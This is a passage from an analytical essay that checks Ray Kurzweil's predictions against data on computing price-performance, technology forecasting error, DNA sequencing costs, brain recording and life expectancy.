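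| Nordhaus | 253 devices, 1850 to 2006 | Speed on standard tasks | 3.6 years overall, but 0.9 to 2.4 after the 1940s |
| AI Impacts, long run | Computers since the 1940s | Instructions, or floating-point operations | 1.5 years, or 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, recent | Cheapest hardware, about 2011 to 2017 | 32-bit peak operations | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending | Peak operations times bits | 1.7 years |

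In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says his recent chart shows a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in computing per dollar since 1939. His final value is garbled in the transcript, but the ratio implies about 56 doublings. Jurvetson's version of the chart shows a 10²¹-fold gain over 128 years, or a doubling every 1.8 years.

Most of the disagreement about long-run growth disappears when the series start in the 1940s. Nordhaus's overall growth rate is low because it includes the century before the 1940s, when machines improved by around 3 percent a year. He found a sharp break in the trend, most likely in 1944. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century, which shows a smooth curve that gradually steepens. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review of four earlier efforts, also describes growth before the 1940s as small and ambiguous.

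Growth after the break was uneven. Nordhaus's rates, which compare the median machine of each decade with that of the next, imply a doubling time of about 19 months between the 1950s and the 1960s and about 29 months between the 1970s and the 1980s. The doubling time then fell to 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s, before rising to about 14 months. The speed of the 1990s helps explain why acceleration seemed so obvious at the time. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computer scientists, remarked that progress seemed to be speeding up. Kurzweil fitted his accelerating curve in 2001, at the end of the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data.

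Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from what they count. AI Impacts reports one collection of machines in which instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per dollar every 7.7 years. The slowest figure in the table, AI Impacts' doubling time of three to five years, is based on 32-bit speeds in a period when chip designers were starting to focus on lower precision. Epoch's measure includes gains from lower precision, so its faster rate needn't mean that progress sped up after 2017.

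The forum essay instead applies Kurzweil's handover argument. On this view, recent studies find slow growth because they cover only one kind of hardware, the GPU, and some successor will restore the longer trend.

### Whether the trend has bent

Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell more slowly from about 2015, but that GPUs and rented cloud computing kept costs falling rapidly overall. This is roughly the pattern Kurzweil expects, in which new technologies take over as progress in older ones slows.

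The trend for AI chips shows no clear bend. Epoch's 1.7-year doubling time has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, but growth was uneven. Computing per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone checking the data in the summer of 2024 could have concluded that the trend was over, or a year later that it was accelerating sharply. The price of a chip already on sale changed little by comparison, with Epoch's modeled price for Nvidia's H100 falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

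A longer comparison is steadier. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, and its rated performance is about 200 times as high. Its price-performance is therefore about 37 times better, which is again a doubling about every 1.7 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that chip speeds at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. If both rates apply to the same chips, performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, which is a similar pace.

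Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives growth of 49 percent a year, but the data behind that figure stop at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The data also use purchase prices for chips, so they wouldn't reflect changes in hourly rental prices or in the price of the other memory in a server. The dashboard therefore can't show whether 2026 broke the trend.

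The doubling time hasn't shortened as Kurzweil said it would, which is evidence against him. His 2001 curve implies a doubling time of about eleven months by the mid-2020s, well outside Epoch's interval. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". That requires a doubling every ten months until 2034. At a steady pace, the gain from 2009 to 2024 should have been about 250,000-fold, but he reports a gain of about 11,200-fold since 2005, a longer period. If growth is accelerating, more of the gain would come later, but growth would have to be fast enough to make up this shortfall by 2034.

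### Exponential or faster

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) formally tested for acceleration. They used six measures of progress, two each for the storage, transmission and processing of information, one that included cost and one that did not. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. Like Kurzweil, they used only record-breaking machines.

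Their test depends on a formula that contains ordinary exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ determines the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential with a fixed doubling time. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time shrinks each year by 0.693 times the size of λ until it reaches zero, when the formula gives infinite performance. With λ at −0.1, for example, a doubling time of eighteen months would shrink by about 25 days a year and reach zero in 22 years.

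Nagy and colleagues estimated λ for each of the six series, allowing for the tendency of neighbouring records to lie on the same side of the curve. Every estimate was negative and statistically significant, so they rejected simple exponential growth. They stress that the infinity is mathematical, physically impossible and different from Kurzweil's singularity, and that the dates the formula gives for it are too uncertain to be meaningful.

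This result seems to support the law of accelerating returns, but a curve made of two ordinary exponentials joined at a break also beat the simple exponential in all six cases. On a score that penalises extra parameters, it did better than the hyperbola in five. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve is best. Progress may therefore have been accelerating all along, as Kurzweil believes, or it may have sped up once, perhaps around the Second World War as Nordhaus found, and then continued at a constant rate. Both possibilities fit the past data about equally well, but they imply very different rates of future progress.

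Other researchers still defend the simple exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which technologies improve at constant yearly rates, and treats S-shaped curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential. Koh and Magee, whose data Nagy and colleagues used, had judged all six trends to be roughly exponential.

The forum essay supports Kurzweil's view with much weaker methods. It draws a double exponential through Kurzweil's own chart by eye, adds the RX 7600, and finds a current doubling time of 0.93 years. On that curve, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times more computing by 2030, compared with about ten times more on an ordinary exponential. One reader asked how the model would perform on past data, but no such test was provided. Another reader, a former chip designer, used a Wikipedia list to calculate that successive hundredfold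 gains since 1997 had taken six, nine and eleven years. Those figures imply that the doubling time lengthened from about 0.9 years to 1.7. AI Impacts had called an earlier version of that list dubious, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Epoch's data allow a rough check on the essay's curve. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the computing that an average dollar bought grew by a factor of about 2.5. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced a factor of nearly 8. Average purchases lag behind the best chip available, so this doesn't refute a claim about record price-performance, but hardware buyers on average haven't seen the extra acceleration.

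### The forecast for 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains a price forecast whose target date has passed. According to AGIRecord, a website that logs predictions about AI, the book's timeline entry for 2019 describes a $1,000 computing device as "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain". He estimated that ability at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review from the time, printed "20 billion", evidently omitting "million", and almost any laptop sold in 2019 would have exceeded that lower figure.

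A fair test needs a cheap, fast device that people could buy in 2019. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 2080 Super, a graphics card for gamers, that July at $699. Each of its 3,072 cores can do two 32-bit operations per clock cycle, and the card runs at up to 1.815 billion cycles per second, which gives a peak of 11.2 trillion operations per second. Its units for AI arithmetic are much faster, but at lower precision.

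| Precision | Peak operations per second | Per $1,000 | Shortfall against 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (standard) | 11.2 trillion | 16 trillion | 1,250 times |
| 16-bit | 89 trillion | 128 trillion | 157 times |
| 8-bit | 178 trillion | 255 trillion | 78 times |
| 4-bit | 357 trillion | 510 trillion | 39 times |

The forecast fails in every row, by margins that vary by a factor of 32. If price-performance kept doubling every 1.7 years, the gap at 32 bits would take about seventeen and a half years to close, and the gap at 4 bits about nine. Reading the price in 1999 dollars would raise the budget to roughly $1,530 and shrink each gap by a third. The forecast would still fail with four times that budget. Including the cost of the rest of the computer, or using real speed instead of peak speed, would widen the gaps.

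Epoch's method, which multiplies operations by bits, brings the card closer still to Kurzweil's prediction. It gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000, a tenth of the predicted figure, but it treats every bit as a calculation. On the same measure, this 2019 gaming card offers more per dollar, even after adjusting for inflation, than the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. AI chips have far more memory and faster connections, and their prices include Nvidia's margins, so the type of machine can affect price-performance as much as six years of progress.

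Kurzweil's 2001 essay had already moved the date when $1,000 would buy the target computing power to around 2023, and that prediction also failed. The RX 7600 offered 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second per $1,000, about 250 times too few. The fastest 8-bit figure in the forum discussion that doesn't rely on skipping zeros is for Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090, which still falls short by a factor of about 48 per $1,000.

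Estimates of the brain's capacity vary widely, and with a lower target of 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the result would depend on the choice of precision. The 2019 card would miss that target at 32 bits but meet it at 16 bits.

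## How far ahead a technology trend can be projected

Kurzweil's price forecast for 2019 failed, but one missed target can't show whether extrapolating prices is a bad method. Testing that requires many forecasts for different technologies, from different starting dates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made more than 6,000 such forecasts and worked out how quickly the errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead.

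### Forecasting from inside the past

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Their model is

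y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n is that year's random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks in this model have lasting effects. If a shortage makes memory chips 20 percent more expensive than expected this year, the forecaster projects from the new price rather than assuming it will return to the old trend line. Forecasts made this way were more accurate on average than those from a line fitted through all the data, especially over short periods.

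The test was a hindcast. For each technology and each possible starting year, it used only the latest six years of costs available at that point, calculated the average yearly change, and projected it up to twenty years ahead. The 6,391 resulting forecasts were then compared with what had happened. Using so little data made many forecasts possible, but longer records improved accuracy.

Transistor prices fluctuate far more than beer prices, so the raw forecast errors weren't comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's year-to-year variability in price and by the growth in error that their model predicted for that horizon. After this adjustment, the errors from different technologies and horizons fell close to a single bell-shaped distribution. This is their most useful result, because forecasters can use the record of polystyrene to help judge how far to trust a forecast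 for transistors.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because it included only technologies that were improving, judged by their full records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. It dropped thirteen others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast beyond about eleven years, although few records were long enough to test this well.

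The method has since had some success with forecasts made in advance. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the method's 95 percent forecast ranges. Farmer helped invent the method, so this isn't an independent assessment, but anyone can check the published forecasts against the prices.

### How the errors grow

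In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

K²(t + t²/m)

where t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and K is the yearly scatter, meaning the standard deviation of those changes in natural logarithms. The first term, t, comes from future shocks, which pile up but partly cancel. The second, t²/m, comes from having misjudged the trend itself, a mistake that grows with every year of the projection. The two terms are equal when t equals m. A forecaster who looks further ahead than the data reach back therefore has more to fear from a wrong trend than from bad luck.

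The formula assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next, but in the data good years tended to follow good years, so the shocks cancelled less. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a convenient correction for long records and long horizons, which multiplies the variance by

(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

where θ is the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. Farmer and Lafond needed a θ of 0.63 to match the errors in their hindcasts, and this nearly doubles the variance. When they instead averaged estimates from the individual technologies they got only 0.25, so the size of the correction is itself uncertain.

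### Whether more information helps

Time is a crude basis for forecasting prices, since they don't fall merely because time passes. An older rule, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright found it in aircraft manufacture in 1936. Lafond and colleagues tested it on 51 technologies and gave it a considerable advantage by using actual production figures for the forecast period. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

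It is hard to tell whether costs fall because of cumulative production or the passage of time, because production usually grows exponentially too. In the transistor data, cumulative production doubled about every 1.2 years, and cost falls by about 44 percent with each doubling on the fitted experience curve. As long as production keeps growing at that rate, a fall of 44 percent per doubling is almost the same line as a fall of 39 percent per year, and price records can't be used to tell which is the real cause.

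Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production slows. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows about 190-fold in nineteen years. If cumulative production grew at half its former rate over that period, Moore's law would still predict a 190-fold gain, but Wright's law would stretch the doubling time to five years and predict only a 14-fold gain. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established that production causes the fall in costs. But growth in the production of anything physical must slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. A forecast of computing prices in 2045 also depends on how many chips people will be buying by then.

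*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to forecast advances in 204 technical measures, such as memory speed. Adding information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers didn't improve on forecasts based on the past record alone.

A closer look at 29 of these measures showed that progress came in jumps. When a measure improved by at least a quarter, the improvement was over within a year about 78 percent of the time. One or two flat years are therefore weak evidence that a trend has ended, and one very good year is weak evidence that it is accelerating.

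### A projection to 2045

The formula gives a margin of error for a forecast of computing prices in 2045, nineteen years after 2026. Suppose a forecaster has twenty yearly changes to work from and a doubling time of 2.5 years, near the slow end of the modern estimates. The central forecast is a 190-fold gain. The bracket in the formula is 19 + 361/20, or about 37, and its square root is 6.1. With an illustrative yearly scatter of 0.2, one standard deviation is 1.2 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 3.4 either way. Computing takes a little over four years to improve by that factor at this pace, so a given price might arrive about four years early or late.

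Farmer and Lafond measured a scatter of 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the working memory of computers. The transistor figure seems the best substitute for the illustrative one, although the price of a transistor isn't quite the price of a calculation. Using it widens the factor from 3.4 to 4.3, and correcting for correlated shocks, with θ at 0.63, widens it further to 7.5.

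One standard deviation covers only about two-thirds of outcomes. A range meant to cover 95 percent would run from about a threefold to an 11,000-fold gain.

The result also depends on which doubling time the forecaster starts with. The table uses the transistor scatter and the correction throughout.

| Doubling time | Central gain, 2026 to 2045 | One-standard-deviation range | Error in the date |
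|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 190-fold | 26-fold to 1,500-fold | About 7 years |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI's series for AI chips) | 2,300-fold | 310-fold to 17,000-fold | About 5 years |
| 16 months (Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2024) | 19,000-fold | 2,600-fold to 150,000-fold | About 4 years |

The first and last central forecasts differ by a factor of 100, and their ranges don't overlap. The choice of series can matter more than the statistical error within a series. The range in the last row is probably too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have more scatter.

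Kurzweil's 2005 condition for 2045 required $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Even at the fastest rate in these rows, a doubling every sixteen months from the RX 7600 graphics card of 2023, $1,000 would buy less than a ten-millionth of that. Random shocks of the size seen in the past couldn't plausibly make up the difference.

### Ceilings that early data can't reveal

Everything so far assumes that the trend has no ceiling. The usual model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve:

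y(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its absolute growth begins to slow. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1 − y/L, so a technology at 1 percent of its ceiling is 1 percent below the exponential, and one at 10 percent is 10 percent below.

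A forecaster would have little chance of noticing a 10 percent shortfall, because it is less than half of one year's typical scatter in transistor prices. But if performance had been doubling every 2.5 years, extending that trend for another nineteen years from this point would give a forecast about twenty times too high. With a sixteen-month doubling time, the forecast would be about 2,000 times too high.

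The error ranges from the hindcasts partly account for the risk that a trend will change, because several of the 53 technologies did change course and those misses are included. But the ranges describe an average technology. If engineers have physical reasons to think a particular technology is close to its limit, they should trust its trend less than the formula suggests.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data usually fails to predict where growth will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about whatever will eventually slow the growth. They construct a family of S-shaped curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceilings and only then start to bend. Even unlimited, error-free measurements taken before the bend couldn't distinguish curves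 with different ceilings.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the more favourable case in which the true curve is logistic. They estimated the ceiling from five slightly noisy points before the midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known in advance. However, their method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and a real forecaster would not know where to centre that range. They also warn that a single estimate is far less certain than the average of 500.

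Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates drift towards twice the current level, whatever the real ceiling is, and suggest treating them as lower bounds. Their example is forecasts of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising.

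*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* uses some 35,000 fits to simulated data to estimate how much of an S-curve is needed to project the rest. Its rule of thumb is that the data must cover at least half of the curve, with each point accurate to within 10 percent. By then the slowdown is already visible. A critic who fits a ceiling to today's computing prices therefore has no firmer basis than a supporter who assumes there is none, unless the critic can derive the ceiling from physics or cost.

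### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where a slowly rising line seems to turn upwards. Kurzweil often says that growth becomes explosive after this point. But moving along the curve by s years multiplies every value by the same number, since e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt), so any stretch looks like any other of the same length once you rescale the vertical axis.

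If you plot ten doublings, from 1 to about 1,000, the line stays near the bottom of the chart for the first six or seven and then rises steeply. If you plot twenty, up to about a million, the tenth is only a thousandth of the full height, and the line seems to turn upwards around the seventeenth. *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's book, points out that this bend, or knee, will always appear near the right-hand edge, so people in every period will think they have just passed it. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the exponential is a straight line with no knee.

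In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil concedes that mathematically an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He says growth is still explosive once it reaches "transformative levels", and gives the early internet as his example. This is reasonable, since the same doubling matters more to society when it adds a billion users than when it adds ten thousand. But the knee, the point where growth seems to turn explosive, is then a feature of the technology's effects, and the price curve can't show where it is. To locate it, someone has to establish separately how much computing would be transformative.

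Theodore Modis, who has fitted logistic curves for decades, argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that its knee comes no later than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that if we are at Kurzweil's knee, only about a tenfold gain remains. The arithmetic is correct for a curve known to be at that point, but Kurzweil's remark about a knee doesn't establish that computing is there, since a chart drawn at 0.001 percent of the ceiling would seem to have a knee too. Modis's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a ceiling eventually, but not within the next tenfold gain.

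### From a price to its uses

Even an accurate forecast of one component's price doesn't predict the cost of the whole system. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen at all. If both trends continue, the cost of wind electricity will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. For solar power, both the panels and the other costs have fallen by about 12 percent a year, so they expect solar electricity to keep getting cheaper.

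How much people will use a technology is harder to forecast than its price. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy would reach 20 percent of world energy consumption by 2027 if its past growth continued, but they had no tested error range for this projection and thought production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. What people will achieve with a technology is even harder to forecast, because there may be no past data to extend.

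Kurzweil's forecast depends on more than cheaper computing. If computing becomes 190 times cheaper by 2045, a laboratory with the same budget will be able to run 190 times as many simulations of a brain circuit. But it will still need measurements of the circuit to put into them, and a surgeon connecting a brain to a computer will still need a safe implant. Progress in brain measurement and implant safety can't be projected from the price of computing, so each needs its own historical record.

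## Measuring the brain, the genome and the human lifespan

Kurzweil needs biology to supply the design of the brain and enough extra years for people alive now to reach 2045, neither of which cheap computing can provide by itself. He expects both because he regards biology as an information technology. In his July 2006 Scientific American essay *Reprogramming Biology*, he wrote that every information technology, now including biology, doubles in capacity and price-performance in less than a year. Enough time has passed to check the essay's claims about DNA sequencing, brain scanning and life expectancy.

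### Sequencing a genome

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical letters, or bases. The human genome has about three billion of them. Kurzweil wrote that sequencing had "come down in price by half annually", from $10 per base in 1990 to under a penny. His figures suggest a slower pace, since a thousandfold fall in sixteen years is ten halvings, or one about every nineteen months. He expected the technology to improve another thousandfold in less than a decade and a billionfold in 25 years.

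The best independent record of DNA sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has tracked them since 2001 at the centres it funds. Its well-known curve of falling costs includes labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the sequencing machines, whose cost NHGRI spreads over three years. The curve leaves out quality control, the development of better methods, and finding and interpreting the differences in a person's DNA.

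The table uses dollar figures from NHGRI, with the first and last values from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's data.

| Period | Cost of a human genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | $95 million to $14 million | About 22 months |
| 2006 to mid-2015 | $14 million to just above $4,000 | About 9 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Just under $1,500 to about $500 | About 4 years |

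The steep fall in cost began in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. Kurzweil describes this kind of switch from one technology to another, and he had forecast rapid progress before it happened. But the costs before and after the switch are not fully comparable, because the new machines rely on an existing reference genome to put their fragments in order. Researchers sequencing a species for the first time would have to pay more. NHGRI allows for part of the difference by assuming that the new machines read each base 30 times, compared with six for the old ones.

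Kurzweil's thousandfold forecast came true easily, because the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 9,000-fold between 2006 and late 2015. For his billionfold forecast to come true, sequencing a genome would have to cost about 1.4 cents in 2031. The cost was $500 in 2022, so it would have to halve every seven months, far faster than the latest pace in the table.

The institute's series stops in 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was slightly larger. Complete Genomics, which sells sequencing machines, wrote of a "sub-$100 genome" in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024). NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they count and that a price may be higher or lower than the cost. Even a true $100 genome would have to become about 7,000 times cheaper by 2031.

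### Recording and mapping the brain

In his 2006 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scans, measured in voxels (the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional image), was doubling each year. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on tompeters.com from around the time of his 2005 book, he predicted working models "of all the regions of the brain, by the late 2020s".

Scans of living people haven't improved nearly that fast. A good research scan in the mid-2000s had voxels of about one cubic millimetre. In 2024 French researchers published images from a scanner with a far stronger magnet than hospitals use, with voxels 0.2 millimetres wide and deep and one millimetre thick. Those voxels are 25 times smaller by volume, which means resolution doubled about every four years. Doubling every year would have improved it about 260,000-fold. Two scans give only a crude trend, and researchers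 have obtained somewhat finer images by scanning for longer, but even those fall far short of Kurzweil's trend line.

He also wrote that the latest scanners could show individual connections between neurons firing in a living brain. Light microscopes could do this in a small patch of an animal's brain, usually after a surgeon had opened or thinned the skull, but nobody could do it across a human brain.

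Neuroscientists have better data on how many neurons they can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, gives their fitted value as 7.4 ± 0.4 years and reports that Anne Urai and colleagues confirmed and extended the pattern in 2021. Urai's group added optical recordings, in which a microscope detects light from active neurons, to the older electrode recordings.

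The post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), on the neuroscience blog xcorr, argues that a doubling time of seven years is now much too long, and suggests perhaps 3.5 years for electrodes and two for imaging. An update to the post says that Stevenson redid the analysis with slightly different models and got somewhat longer doubling times. His lab's page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, covers only electrodes and still describes a doubling about every seven years.

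The choice of doubling time greatly affects the projection. The last column below covers growth from a million neurons, roughly the number that optical microscopes had recorded at once in a mouse by 2021, to the human brain's 86 billion.

| Doubling time | Gain from 2005 to 2029 | From a million neurons to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Kurzweil's rate for scanning) | 17 million-fold | 16 years |
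| 2 years (xcorr, imaging) | 4,100-fold | 33 years |
| 3.5 years (xcorr, electrodes) | 120-fold | 57 years |
| 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 9.5-fold | 121 years |

Kurzweil's rate was for resolution, so the table doesn't test his claim directly, but it does show that even the fastest of the other rates falls thousands of times short of a yearly doubling by 2029. The optical rate may also be hard to sustain in larger brains, because brain tissue scatters light and hides deeper regions.

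xcorr suggests, though, that researchers might gain most of their understanding of the brain from recording far fewer than all its neurons, much as a pollster learns about a country from a thousand voters. If so, the slow growth in recordings matters less, but Kurzweil can no longer use the growth rate to predict when researchers will understand the brain, because nobody knows how many neurons they need to record.

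A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Researchers published the map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. If that pace continued, a map of a human brain would take about nineteen more doublings, or about 83 years. Two animals are far too few to establish a trend, and better software could speed up the tracing, but a complete human map by 2029 looks impossible. A map of mouse cortex published in 2025 contains about half a billion connections but covers only one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

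A wiring map also doesn't fully explain how a brain works. Neuroscientists had the worm's map for decades but couldn't predict its behaviour from the wiring alone, partly because the map doesn't record how strong each connection is or which chemical signals spread outside the wires. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fly in 2024, when they built a simple computer simulation from its wiring and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. They did this for particular circuits without a full model of the fly, and a wiring map would be very useful even if it only helped researchers choose which neurons to study.

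Kurzweil compared the brain project to the Human Genome Project, which looked hopeless in 1989, when scientists had sequenced a ten-thousandth of the genome, but still finished on time. The comparison works for mapping the brain but not for understanding it. A map, like a genome, has a known size, so researchers can say what fraction they have done, but nobody can say what 1 percent of understanding would be. In 2005 Kurzweil cited models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred, but a model can reproduce a few test results without capturing what the region does.

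### A year back for every year lived

In 2006 Kurzweil expected that "within 15 years", or by 2021, medicine would be "adding more than a year each year to remaining life expectancy". People who discuss life extension call this longevity escape velocity. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey described the idea early on in *Escape Velocity* (2004).

A simple model shows how fast medicine would have to improve. In later life, the death rate climbs by roughly 10 percent with each year of age. Suppose that medical progress also lowers the rate at every age by a fraction c each year:

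death rate = A × e^(bx − ct)

Here x is age, t is the calendar year, A sets the starting level and b is about 0.1. A person ages one year per calendar year, so their risk of death grows at the rate b − c. Escape velocity requires c, the rate at which death rates fall, to be at least b, or about 10 percent a year at every age. In this model life expectancy rises by about c/b years per year, so a yearly gain of a fifth of a year corresponds to death rates falling by only 2 percent a year.

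S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), and his colleagues studied life expectancy in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, an account of their 2024 paper, reports that the world's longest-lived populations gained an average of only six and a half years after 1990. The data run to 2019, so life expectancy rose by about 2.7 months (roughly a fifth of a year) annually, and the gains were slowing in most of the countries. Even in Hong Kong, the team expects only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

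Two other studies also found a slowdown before the pandemic. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) dates it to around 2011. The other study compared people by year of birth and found that the pace of improvement had dropped by 37 to 52 percent, according to HealthDay's *pace of improvement in life expectancy has declined*. More than half of that drop came from slower progress in reducing deaths under the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that few remain to be prevented. This makes the slowdown weaker evidence about what a treatment for ageing could do.

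Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful findings in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, which covers 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s and early 2000s to 55 and 35 days in 2018–19. But in the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, gains slowed much less, and were still 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. This suggests that life expectancy probably hasn't reached a limit. Two years before Kurzweil's deadline, however, it was rising at best at a fifth of the pace he required, and the pandemic then lowered it in many countries.

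These figures are for life expectancy at birth, while Kurzweil's forecast concerns the years a person has left, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap. The older trend doesn't support him either, because it is linear. His 2006 essay cites James Oeppen and James Vaupel, who found that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by a steady three months per year for 160 years.

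Kurzweil has changed his date for reaching escape velocity since 2021. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, an extract from his latest book, forecast it "by around 2030" for "the most diligent and informed people". On the science programme StarTalk, he gave 2029 for those "in touch with the technology". In 2026, The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reported his date as 2032.

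He also says that progress is well under way. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes him as saying that when you lose a year, "you get back four months", and The News International puts the figure at about five. Part of that gain may not come from medical progress. The US life table quoted in 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news report, gives a man of 60 another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. Living through that year shortens his remaining life expectancy by only nine months, because he has survived the risk of dying at 60. The table assumes no medical progress, so the other three months should not be counted as a gain from medicine.

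Limiting the forecast to diligent people makes it harder to test. Such people tend to be richer and healthier than average, and in 2014 the top 1 percent of American earners already lived to about 87 (men) or 89 (women). To show that treatments lengthened lives, researchers would have to compare deaths from all causes among people who took the treatments and similar people who didn't, probably for decades. They can't test the forecast with a national life table unless diligent people become a large share of the population.

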